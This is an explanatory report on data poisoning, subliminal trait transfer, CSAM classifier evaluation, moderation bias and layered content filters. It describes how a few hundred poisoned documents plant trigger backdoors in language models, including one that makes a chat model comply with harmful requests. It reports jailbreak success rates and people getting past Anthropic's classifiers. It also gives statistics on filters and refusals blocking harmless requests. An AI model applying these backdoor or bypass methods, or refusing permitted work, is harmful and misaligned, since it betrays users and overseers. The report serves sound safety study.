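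No experiment has measured text and image filters in the same way. The case for a real difference between them is strongest for closed models, because an outsider can't retrain a closed model and has to rely on what it learned in training. For open models, the results show that filtering makes misuse more expensive than other safeguards do, but the computing cost is less than $100 by O'Brien's and Maiwald's figures.

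### Poisoned documents

A filter that removed every hazardous document could still leave other harmful data. Rathi and Radford note that some text may improve a dangerous ability without containing dangerous knowledge, so a classifier that looks for such knowledge would miss it. An attacker can also write documents to change how a model behaves. This is called data poisoning, and a common aim is to plant a backdoor that responds to a hidden trigger.

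Researchers used to measure the difficulty of poisoning a model by the percentage of training data an attacker had to poison. On that assumption, an attacker who needed 0.1% of a huge dataset would have to plant an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and gave larger models more clean data, as developers normally do. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

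The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A larger dataset therefore gives an attacker more places to plant text without requiring much more of it.

The same pattern appeared in two further experiments. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, but only if the trigger was present. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed.

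So few documents would be hard to find by reading samples. If the average document in the largest dataset were 1,000 tokens long, the 250 would be scattered among 260 million. Someone reading 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. Software can scan the whole dataset, but it has to be told what to look for. A scan might well have caught the documents in the main experiment, because they contained gibberish. More careful attackers could write plausible text, and Souly and colleagues cite a method for teaching a model a response that appears nowhere in the training data. Output testing has the same weakness, since the model seems normal to a tester who doesn't know the trigger.

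The study doesn't show that someone could backdoor a commercial product this way. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training survives the safety training that follows, and earlier research is inconclusive. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might need more poisoned documents.

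### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Data can also carry a trait without anyone intending it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* to find out when this happens.

The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as the wolf, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. They then take the same model without the instruction about wolves, called the "student", and fine-tune it on 10,000 of the remaining lists. Finally, they ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

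Before fine-tuning, one model from the Qwen family mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The increase after fine-tuning depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. When Nief and colleagues used the model's default system prompt for both fine-tuning and testing, the figure reached 50.4%. With a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT, it reached 97.9%. A person reading the fine-tuning lists would see only numbers, and a filter for animal words would find nothing to remove.

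However, the effect was fragile. When the researchers fine-tuned the student with the default system prompt but tested it with no system prompt, mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. The students learned the preference through LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The effect was strongest when this set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. It never appeared for some animals, such as dolphins, or in Llama 3.1, one of the model families they tried.

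Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Their conclusion fits the models they could examine, but Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently in OpenAI's models, using the company's own fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies. Nief's team also tested only harmless preferences for animals, trees and bands. The sensitivity to system prompts is still a problem for auditors, who could easily miss the trait if they tested the student with the wrong prompt.

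### What records of origin could add

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the developer collected it and, if a model wrote it, which model and with what instructions. It can supply information that the document lacks. The number lists look harmless, but a record of the teacher's instructions would show that someone had told it to love wolves. If a developer later discovered a fault in a model, the developer could also use the records to find every dataset that the model had helped to write.

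Records could also make poisoned documents easier to find. Two hundred and fifty documents might look unremarkable one at a time, but stand out if most came from the same new website or from pages edited just before the developer copied them. Souly and colleagues note that defenders have the advantage of moving second, because the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the documents. If someone discovers a trigger after release, the developer can trace the documents that contain it to their source and check what else came from there.

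The record should include a hash of each document, because web pages change or disappear. Hashes that LAION had recorded earlier let it check entries in LAION-5B even if their links no longer worked.

A developer can easily keep such records for text that its own models generate, but doing so for web text is much harder because AI-written pages often carry no label. Even text from a reputable source may have been altered. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and the records would correctly list every altered page as coming from Wikipedia.

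## OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

Thiel and the mOSCAR team both relied on a CSAM classifier from Thorn that had no published model card at the time. A model card describes what a model is for, what data its developer used, how well it performs and where it fails. OpenAI published the first one for a CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026, when it released a new classifier for images. OpenAI reports in the card that recall was much lower for abuse images tagged as Black than for those tagged as other groups. Nobody could have discovered this by prompting ChatGPT, and outsiders can't repeat the test because they can't lawfully possess the images.

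### What the classifier scores

The classifier estimates how likely an image is to be CSAM, even if no organisation has catalogued that image. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's general moderation model cannot replace a dedicated CSAM detector, because the model's category for sexual content involving minors covers only text.

The classifier also gives a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI says it is the first widely available CSAM classifier to include one, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026) reports that police and non-profit organisations have found it increasingly hard to keep up with the volume of material. A photograph may show a child who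 is in danger now, so investigators have reason to examine photographs before AI-generated images.

If the classifier marks a generated image as a photograph, investigators may waste time looking for a child who doesn't exist. Marking a photograph as generated may delay help for a real child. A generated image can also depict a real child, so there may be a victim even when the classifier correctly scores an image as generated.

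OpenAI provides the classifier free through its API to organisations it approves, but gives them only black-box access. These organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, the US organisation that receives such reports, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST is a non-profit that makes open-source safety software, and its review tool, Coop, supported the classifier from the first day.

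### Training on abuse images or combining nudity and age

OpenAI could not lawfully have collected abuse images from the web. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI's partnership with NCMEC allowed it to train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. NCMEC also helped design the classifier.

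Other developers avoid using illegal training data by combining two models, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age. The software flags an image as possible CSAM if the models' scores indicate both nudity and a child. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that this method can miss an image in which the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. A model trained on confirmed abuse images can learn other signs.

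The combined method also misses an image if either of its parts fails. For example, if the nudity detector caught 95% of the relevant images, the age estimator caught 85%, and their mistakes were independent, the combination would catch only about 81%. It can raise a false alarm even when both parts are right. A parent's photo of a toddler in the bath shows nudity and a child, but it is normally lawful.

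An advantage of the combined method is that outside auditors can test its parts without permission from anyone who holds illegal images. They can test the age estimator on ordinary portraits and the nudity detector on legal pornography, although these tests don't measure how well the combination detects CSAM. The most relevant test of a classifier trained directly on CSAM requires the same kind of restricted data as its training.

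François and colleagues say that a safety engineer choosing a tool usually can't find out which of the two methods a vendor uses. Fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for new abuse material, and most platforms that disclose an outside supplier name Thorn or Google.

### Offline and live evaluation

OpenAI evaluated its classifier offline and online. In an offline evaluation, the developer measures recall and the false positive rate on labelled images that it kept out of the training data. The card also has a section on removing duplicates, which matters because a classifier can score well on copies of its training images without being able to recognise new ones.

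The offline result depends on which images are in the test. NCMEC's data comes from past cases, so it includes only abuse that somebody found and reported. Some of that abuse may have been found by older software. Images that people and software tend to overlook are probably scarce in the data, and the classifier's recall on them could be lower than in the test.

In an online evaluation, the classifier scores images that people upload to a live service, and reviewers check the ones it flags. This gives a realistic figure for precision but not for recall, since nobody checks the unflagged images.

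A developer can estimate the number of missed images by comparing two classifiers. Suppose each finds 100 abusive images among the same uploads, with 80 found by both. If their misses were unrelated, the estimated total would be 100 × 100 / 80, or 125, and each classifier would have a recall of 80%. But two image classifiers probably miss many of the same images, in which case the true total would be higher than 125 and their recall lower than 80%.

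### Why most flags can be wrong when abuse is rare

According to ROOST, OpenAI's card explains why precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. The main reason is arithmetic. If p is the share of images that are abusive, then

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)).

Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million images, of which 100 are abusive, and its classifier has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier correctly flags 90 of the abusive images and wrongly flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Its precision is about 0.9%, because 90 of roughly 10,090 flags are correct.

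The table applies the same classifier to 10 million images with different shares of abuse.

| Share of images that are abusive | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500,000 | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

A developer who tested this classifier on equal numbers of abusive and harmless images would measure a precision of 99.9%. A customer who expected the same precision on ordinary uploads would be badly unprepared for the review work. If only one upload in 100,000 is abusive, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 0.0009%, or nine in a million harmless images, for half of the images it flags to be abusive.

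Hash matching makes the classifier's task harder in this respect. If a service removes known CSAM before it runs the classifier, abuse is even rarer among the images that remain.

### The 48% figure and the partners' results

OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images users uploaded. By its estimate, switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flags by 48% with little change in how much abuse it caught, and each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct.

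The second result follows from the first. If the old tool flagged F images and T of them were abusive, its precision was T/F. The new tool flags 0.52F images, and about T of them are abusive, so its precision is about T/(0.52F), or 1.92 times the old figure.

Neither result shows the actual precision. If 1% of the old tool's flags were correct, about 1.9% of the new tool's would be. If 40% of the old tool's flags were correct, 77% of the new tool's would be. The old tool's precision can't have been above 52%, because the new tool's would then exceed 100%.

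AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) points out that the comparison also doesn't show that the new classifier finds more abuse. If the old tool missed many abusive images, the new one probably misses about as many. But reviewers can confirm the same number of cases with about half the work.

Three companies that tried the classifier early also reported results, and Newsroom America relays one figure from each.

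- fal, which hosts image and video generators for other developers, said its reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a measure of precision, but only for the images with the highest scores.
- invideo AI, which makes a video generator, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules and on how it groups images into cases, so it isn't a measure of precision.
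- SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, said the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a measure of recall for one type of material.

The first figure is the most useful to other companies because people outside OpenAI checked the images. But a service with fewer abusive uploads than fal should expect lower precision at the same threshold. None of the three figures shows how many abusive photographs the classifier missed.

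### Choosing a threshold

The table shows three possible thresholds for sending images to a reviewer at the invented service, where 100 of 10 million images are abusive. The error rates are also invented, and the last column assumes a reviewer spends ten seconds on each flagged image.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Abusive images missed | Harmless images flagged | Hours of review |
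|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 30 | 1,000 | 3 |
| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 28 |
| Low | 97% | 1% | 3 | 100,000 | 278 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more abusive images but adds 450 false flags for each one. Lowering it from medium to low catches only seven more and adds nearly 13,000 false flags for each. Each false flag may expose a family's private photo to a stranger or lead the service to block lawful material.

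If the service had only enough reviewers for 30 hours of work, the low threshold could be worse than the medium one, because most of the flagged images, possibly including some abusive ones, would wait in a queue. Sorting the queue by score reduces this problem. Google's comparable classifier gives each file a review priority, which Google's partners use to decide which files to check first. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its general moderation model, also advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

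The best threshold also depends on the task. Investigators who search a suspect's computer may expect to find much more abuse than a social network does, so a smaller proportion of the images they flag at a low threshold would be false flags. A developer who is cleaning training data can delete every flagged image without reviewing it, as the mOSCAR team did with whole documents. False flags then lead only to the loss of some harmless data, unless they disproportionately remove certain groups or subjects.

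OpenAI's comparison uses a better classifier to find the same amount of abuse with fewer flags. A company with enough reviewers could instead lower the threshold until the new classifier flagged as many images as the old one, and would probably find more abuse. To estimate how much more, it would need recall and false positive rates at several thresholds. Rodriguez and colleagues say the card gives substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall.

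### Which children's images it misses

Rodriguez and colleagues highlight the card's results by race. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. The classifier therefore missed about 39% of the images tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups (10% to 16%).

A single recall figure could easily hide this gap. If 5% of a test set were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, overall recall would be 85.7%, only 1.3 points lower.

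Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test included very few images tagged as Black. With 100 independent images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 71%, still far below the next group. But abuse images often come in series showing the same child, so 100 images of five children are much weaker evidence than 100 images of 100 children.

The gap may exist because the training data contained too few images of Black children, or because the images tagged as Black were darker or of lower quality. ROOST says the card reports weaker performance on images of the youngest children, so age could also widen the gap if a larger share of the images tagged as Black showed very young children. OpenAI could check this by comparing the classifier's performance on children of similar ages across racial groups.

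Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the result matters in practice only if the test set resembles real cases, and that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. Two children with the same tag can have very different skin tones, so the average for a group may hide an even larger gap for some of its members.

Adjusting the threshold would only partly solve the problem. Lowering it for every image would catch more of those tagged as Black but add false flags in every group. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require software to guess a child's race, which would introduce new errors. Better training data seems more promising, but OpenAI can't collect it without organisations that hold abuse images lawfully, and their collections differ. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on the UK's Child Abuse Image Database to perform differently from OpenAI's.

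A company that knows about the gap can already act on it, for example by sending more borderline images to human reviewers. François and colleagues made this argument in April 2026, seven months before the card appeared. They wrote that organisations often give up on child-safety tools because they can't evaluate them, and that the lack of technical information had halted some child-safety programmes in the European Union.

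### Whether companies should publish their failures

Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the card and say OpenAI deserves credit for revealing the racial gap, but they expect the company to investigate the causes and show improvement. They think other classifiers probably have similar biases, since researchers have found them in text moderation and image filtering. Without model cards from Thorn, Google and other providers, nobody can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs.

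François co-wrote both articles on model cards and is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to Coop. She therefore has an interest in the classifier's success, although the article draws attention to its most damaging result.

Companies worry that publishing such results will attract criticism or even legal liability. A firm that discloses a recall of 61.3% for one group risks bad press, while a competitor with a worse classifier can stay silent. A lawyer might also use the card to argue that the company knew its product was failing some children. Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the failures exist whether or not anyone discloses them, and that people must identify them before they can fix them or measure progress. They add that transparency has reduced racial bias in other areas of image recognition.

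This is a good argument that the public needs the figures, but a weaker one that a company would volunteer them. François and colleagues call the problem a "tragedy of first movers", because no company wants to publish imperfect results before its competitors do. Model cards became common elsewhere in AI partly because hundreds of models compete for developers' attention. Child-safety tools have few suppliers and few buyers, and switching between them is expensive, so suppliers face less pressure to publish.

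Buyers could create some of that pressure. Coop displays a model card for every outside tool it supports, even if the supplier has left the fields empty, so buyers can see which suppliers report recall by race. Regulators could require these figures, which would remove the disadvantage of publishing first.

Another objection is that offenders could use information about a classifier's weaknesses to avoid detection. François and colleagues answer that secrecy is a poor defence by itself, because determined attackers find weaknesses anyway, and that a service should have several safeguards so that getting past one is not enough. Their answer is convincing for overall error rates, which help a safety team more than an offender and which OpenAI can publish without releasing the classifier's weights. It is less convincing for the weights, because someone who had them could test images privately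 until one passed.

### What a custodian of the images could test

Readers of the card still have to trust OpenAI's figures. They can't check whether the labels are right, whether the test was unusually easy, or whether OpenAI has changed the classifier behind the API since it ran the test. They also can't look for gaps that OpenAI did not report, such as low recall for very young girls with dark skin. Approved users can measure precision on their own flagged images, as fal did, but they have no lawful test set for measuring recall.

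Comparing two model cards would not solve the problem either. If one company reported 90% recall and another 85%, the first might have used easier images, a lower threshold or a narrower definition of CSAM.

François and colleagues propose that an organisation such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation run a closed test server. It would work in four steps:

1. The organisation assembles verified images, with labels for the type of content, the victims' apparent demographics and whether AI generated the image, and keeps them on secure computers.
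2. A developer submits its classifier without receiving any of the images.
3. The organisation runs the classifier and compares its scores with the labels.
4. The developer receives results for each type of image in a standard format that it can publish in a model card.

Hospitals and researchers use similar arrangements for medical records. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access reverses the roles, because the model stays on the developer's servers and auditors access it there.

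If Thorn, Google and OpenAI submitted their classifiers, the custodian could set each one's threshold to give the same false positive rate and compare recall. It could also check whether the racial gap is specific to OpenAI's classifier and test combinations of age, sex and skin tone that no developer had reported. Repeating the tests after every update would provide independent evidence of whether a developer had closed a gap it claimed to have closed.

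The test set would also need many harmless images, including difficult ones such as family beach photos, medical pictures and legal pornography. Showing with 95% confidence that the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.001% would require running it on about 300,000 randomly chosen harmless images without it flagging any. These images are legal, so the custodian could obtain them more easily than the abusive ones.

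The choice of custodian matters because NCMEC helped to train, test and design OpenAI's classifier. If NCMEC used images from the same collection to compare that classifier with its rivals, OpenAI would have an advantage. A fair test would need images that no developer had trained on, perhaps from a different organisation. The custodian would also have to limit how often developers could submit a classifier, since a company that received results after every small change could adjust its model to suit the test.

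In its card, OpenAI calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has begun a study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurately tools detect CSAM. Portnoff also worked on Thorn's progress report and the study of blonde hair and glasses. François and colleagues argue that companies should publish the imperfect results they already have instead of waiting for shared benchmarks.

A closed server would still test classifiers only on abuse that somebody had already found. It could show which classifier works best on those images, but not what share of new abuse on a particular platform goes undetected. Reports to hotlines don't measure that share either. ROOST notes that the number of reports may rise because more companies start using detection tools, even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

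## Content filters in deployed chatbots and image generators

Content filters sometimes block harmless requests, and a test that counts only unsafe answers doesn't detect this mistake. Researchers can measure wrongful blocking by sending harmless material straight to the filter. They can also measure what each safeguard contributes by running the same prompts with some safeguards switched off, but this usually requires the developer's cooperation.

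### Harmless texts that moderation services flag

A moderation service takes text and returns flags or scores for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. Customers can submit any text, so a researcher can test the classifier without going through a chatbot. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) uses this approach to audit OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's moderation service, Jigsaw's Perspective, Meta's Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt.

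The researchers submitted 543,859 short texts, mostly online comments, and 23,722 generally longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. Human raters had already labelled the short texts as harmful or harmless. For films and television, the researchers used age ratings and treated a summary as harmless if the rating allowed viewers of 13 or 14. They also tagged texts about any of nine groups: men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, white people, non-white people and disabled people.

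Their measure, speech suppression, compares error rates on harmless texts only:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts.

A value of 2 means the service wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general. For services that return scores instead of flags, the researchers divided the group's median score by the overall median. The table gives the worst-affected group for each service.

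| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Google (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| OpenAI (scores) | Non-Christian, 3.26 | Women, 1.88 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |
| Claude (flags) | White, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |

A service with a high ratio can still block few texts. OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 20% of harmless short texts but only 3% of longer ones. Its ratio of 5.05 for men therefore means that it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the longer texts about them, while its ratio of 2.19 for non-Christian religions means that it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of the short texts about those religions. Claude's results for short texts are inconsistent, because the paper gives an overall false positive rate of 60% and a ratio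 of 1.97, which together imply a rate above 100%.

The most consistent problem was with texts about non-Christian religions, which all the services wrongly flagged more often or scored higher, even after regression controlled for text length, slurs and the other groups. Most services did not treat texts about straight people worse than other texts. In the short texts, the marginalised group usually fared worse than its counterpart, except on race, where the pattern was mixed. The longer texts showed no such clear pattern.

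The high ratios for men may partly reflect where the texts came from. Nearly half of the longer texts about men came from a collection that OpenAI assembled to test moderation, compared with 13% of those about women. If those texts are harder to judge than film plots, the ratio for men would be higher even for a service that treated men and women alike.

The services made fewer mistakes on the longer texts overall, but among texts of the same type, every service except Llama Guard was more likely to make a mistake as the word count rose. The researchers suggest that the summaries were easier because they came from sites such as Wikipedia and contained little inappropriate content. A film's full script would probably draw more flags than its summary.

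### Why the services flag them

Proebsting and colleagues read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts of each type from each service. For OpenAI's endpoint, 42 of the short texts were political and 29 of the longer ones contained violence, such as a shooting in a film. The flag categories also matched stereotypes. Services tended to flag texts about disability for self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions for hate, and texts about both straight and LGBT people for sexual content.

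One of the datasets inserts different identity words into otherwise identical phrases, so any difference in how a filter treats them must come from the word. OpenAI had trained its endpoint with a similar method, and its suppression ratio on this dataset was 0 or close to it for seven of the nine groups. The exceptions were straight people, at 1.83, and LGBT people, at 3.59. The ratio for non-Christian religions was 0.1 on this dataset but 2.19 across all the short texts, so an auditor who used only these artificial phrases would have missed that problem.

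Whether a flag is wrong depends on the purpose of the service. Google's service has categories for ordinary subjects, including health and religion, and the researchers took each text's highest score in any category. A high religion score for a story about a Muslim family is correct, and the story is suppressed only if a customer blocks everything about religion. This probably explains part of Google's ratio of 3.58. Film ratings are only one standard, and a company that makes a chatbot for young children might reasonably block some of what a 13-year-old can watch.

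The audit did not measure how much harmful text the services missed, so a service that never flagged anything would have had a perfect result. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined both missed hate speech and wrongly flagged text, using five million queries to five commercial services. These services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. As a result, they flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech, but missed hate that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

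### Filters that change without notice

A single audit can also go out of date when a company changes its service. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system that repeats the same test at regular intervals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). It sends 3,121 Wikipedia passages about 421 social issues to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat them.

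Each system refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the passages. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. But OpenAI had not announced two other changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing passages about abortion medication in early September. Dai and colleagues note that both changes coincided with political events but do not show that the events caused them.

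Testing the endpoint alongside the chatbots helps show where a refusal comes from. If the endpoint allows a passage that GPT-5 refuses, the refusal must come from the model or another filter. The test is narrow, though, because few people ask a chatbot to repeat encyclopedia passages. A model might refuse to repeat a passage about abortion medication but still answer questions about the medication.

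### Image filters and photos of women

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three image classifiers on photos of people that they assumed were all harmless. The first was the NSFW classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B. The second was the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which replaces a flagged picture with a black one. The third, which the researchers call NSFW-CNN, helped filter the RedCaps dataset. About half of the photos came from CC3M, the web dataset that Creţu and colleagues also used, and the rest came from MSCOCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes.

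| Share of photos wrongly flagged | Women, CC3M | Men, CC3M | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

LAION's classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so its mistakes depended heavily on who was in the photo. The CC3M sample contained 1.75 photos of men for every photo of women. Filtering the sample with this classifier would raise the ratio to 2.14, which is another case of what Hong and colleagues call exclusion amplification.

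The researchers covered random areas of a picture and measured how the score from LAION's classifier changed, to find out which parts mattered. Women's faces had the most influence. In one photo, the score depended mainly on a woman's face, although the man next to her was showing much more skin. This method needs only the classifier's scores, so an auditor could use it with black-box access if the developer allowed many queries.

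Some of the flags in CC3M may have been correct, because its creators collected images from the web with few restrictions. The researchers had no separate labels for sexual content to check the flags against. But the gap also appears in MSCOCO, where LAION's classifier flagged photos of women about six times as often as photos of men.

The classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. This doesn't necessarily benefit people with darker skin. A classifier that is less sensitive to darker skin would produce fewer false positives but also miss more abuse, as OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images does for children tagged as Black. Leu and colleagues couldn't check for this because they had no reliable set of sexual images and considered it unethical to download one.

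A developer can report both how often a filter misses what it should block and how often it flags what it should allow. When OpenAI released 4o image generation in March 2025, users could not edit realistic photos of children, so a classifier had to sort uploaded pictures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, in a test on close to 4,000 images, the classifier correctly identified 97% of the realistic children but only 77.6% of the realistic adults. OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children.

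The classifier's precision for children was 80%, so about 270 of its roughly 1,350 "child" labels were wrong. The share of "child" labels that are wrong would be higher among ordinary uploads if most of them show adults, and some adults would be unable to edit their own photos.

### What the chat model's refusals add

Like the later Images 2.5, the 4o system had three layers of protection: refusals by the chat model, a prompt filter and an output filter. OpenAI tested the system on three sets of prompts, first with only the two filters active and then with the chat model's refusals added. An automated grader judged the results.

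| Prompts | Safeguards | Results that were not unsafe | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human red teamers | Filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| | Filters and refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated automatically | Filters only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| | Filters and refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Based on real-world use | Filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| | Filters and refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

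On the automatically generated prompts, adding the refusals reduced unsafe results by 0.6 percentage points (from 3.1% to 2.5%) but increased wrongful refusals by 6.9 points (from 10.1% to 17.0%). On the red teamers' prompts, unsafe results fell by 1.6 points and wrongful refusals rose by 8.5 points, which is a somewhat better trade-off. On prompts based on real-world use, both changes were only 0.3 points.

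The difference between the sets probably arises because the harmless requests in the first two were close to the limits of OpenAI's policy, while few ordinary requests are. But the real-world prompts also led to unsafe results more than twice as often as the automatically generated ones, and OpenAI does not explain why. A tester who used only adversarial prompts would have overestimated both how safe the system was and how much it annoyed ordinary users.

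Equal changes in percentage points can affect very different numbers of requests when harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose that 10,000 of a million requests are harmful and that the real-world figures apply. The chat model's refusals would prevent 30 unsafe pictures and turn away 2,970 harmless requests. That could be worthwhile if the 30 pictures were sexual deepfakes of real people, but probably not if they were mildly violent cartoons, so an average over all categories isn't enough to judge whether the refusals are justified.

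Results for single categories would be more useful, but they are based on fewer prompts. For erotic content, the refusals reduced the share of unsafe results from 2.9% to 2.1% on 364 examples from human testers. That is a difference of about three pictures, which could be due to chance.

The three layers can be switched on or off in eight combinations, and OpenAI published results for two. Those results don't show how many wrongful refusals came from the prompt filter and how many from the output filter, or how the chat model would perform alone. A layer's measured effect also depends on which others are active, so one that seems to add little to the others might add a lot on its own.

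OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports results for the prompt and image checks separately. In instant mode, adding the prompt check to the image check raised the share of violating images caught by only 8.8 percentage points, because the two checks mostly caught the same images. Adding the image check to the prompt check raised that share by about 19 points. A company that could run only one check would get more protection from the image check, although blocking a prompt early saves the computation needed to generate the image.

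However, the card gives no rate of wrongful refusals, and neither does OpenAI's later card for Images 2.5. Those 8.8 points might come with very few refusals of harmless requests or with a great many. The 2025 report gives less detail about the filters but is still the better guide to how protection affects users with harmless requests.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published figures for the protection, wrongful refusals and computing requirements of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and uses a language model to turn the list into training examples.

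Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

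Claude's own training had blocked only 14% of the prompts, so most of the protection came from the filter. Testing only the finished product would not have revealed this. As with image models, persistent users can still get past the filter. In a week-long public test that February, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts, and four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions.

Anthropic's newer system uses much less compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and counted a serious failure when one attack produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

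| Design | Computing cost relative to older design | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks of requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Check of Claude's internal activations first, classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

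The last design adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The added cost is small because the first check reuses calculations Claude has already made, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to the larger classifier. The saving came with a slightly higher refusal rate than that of the design above it in the table.

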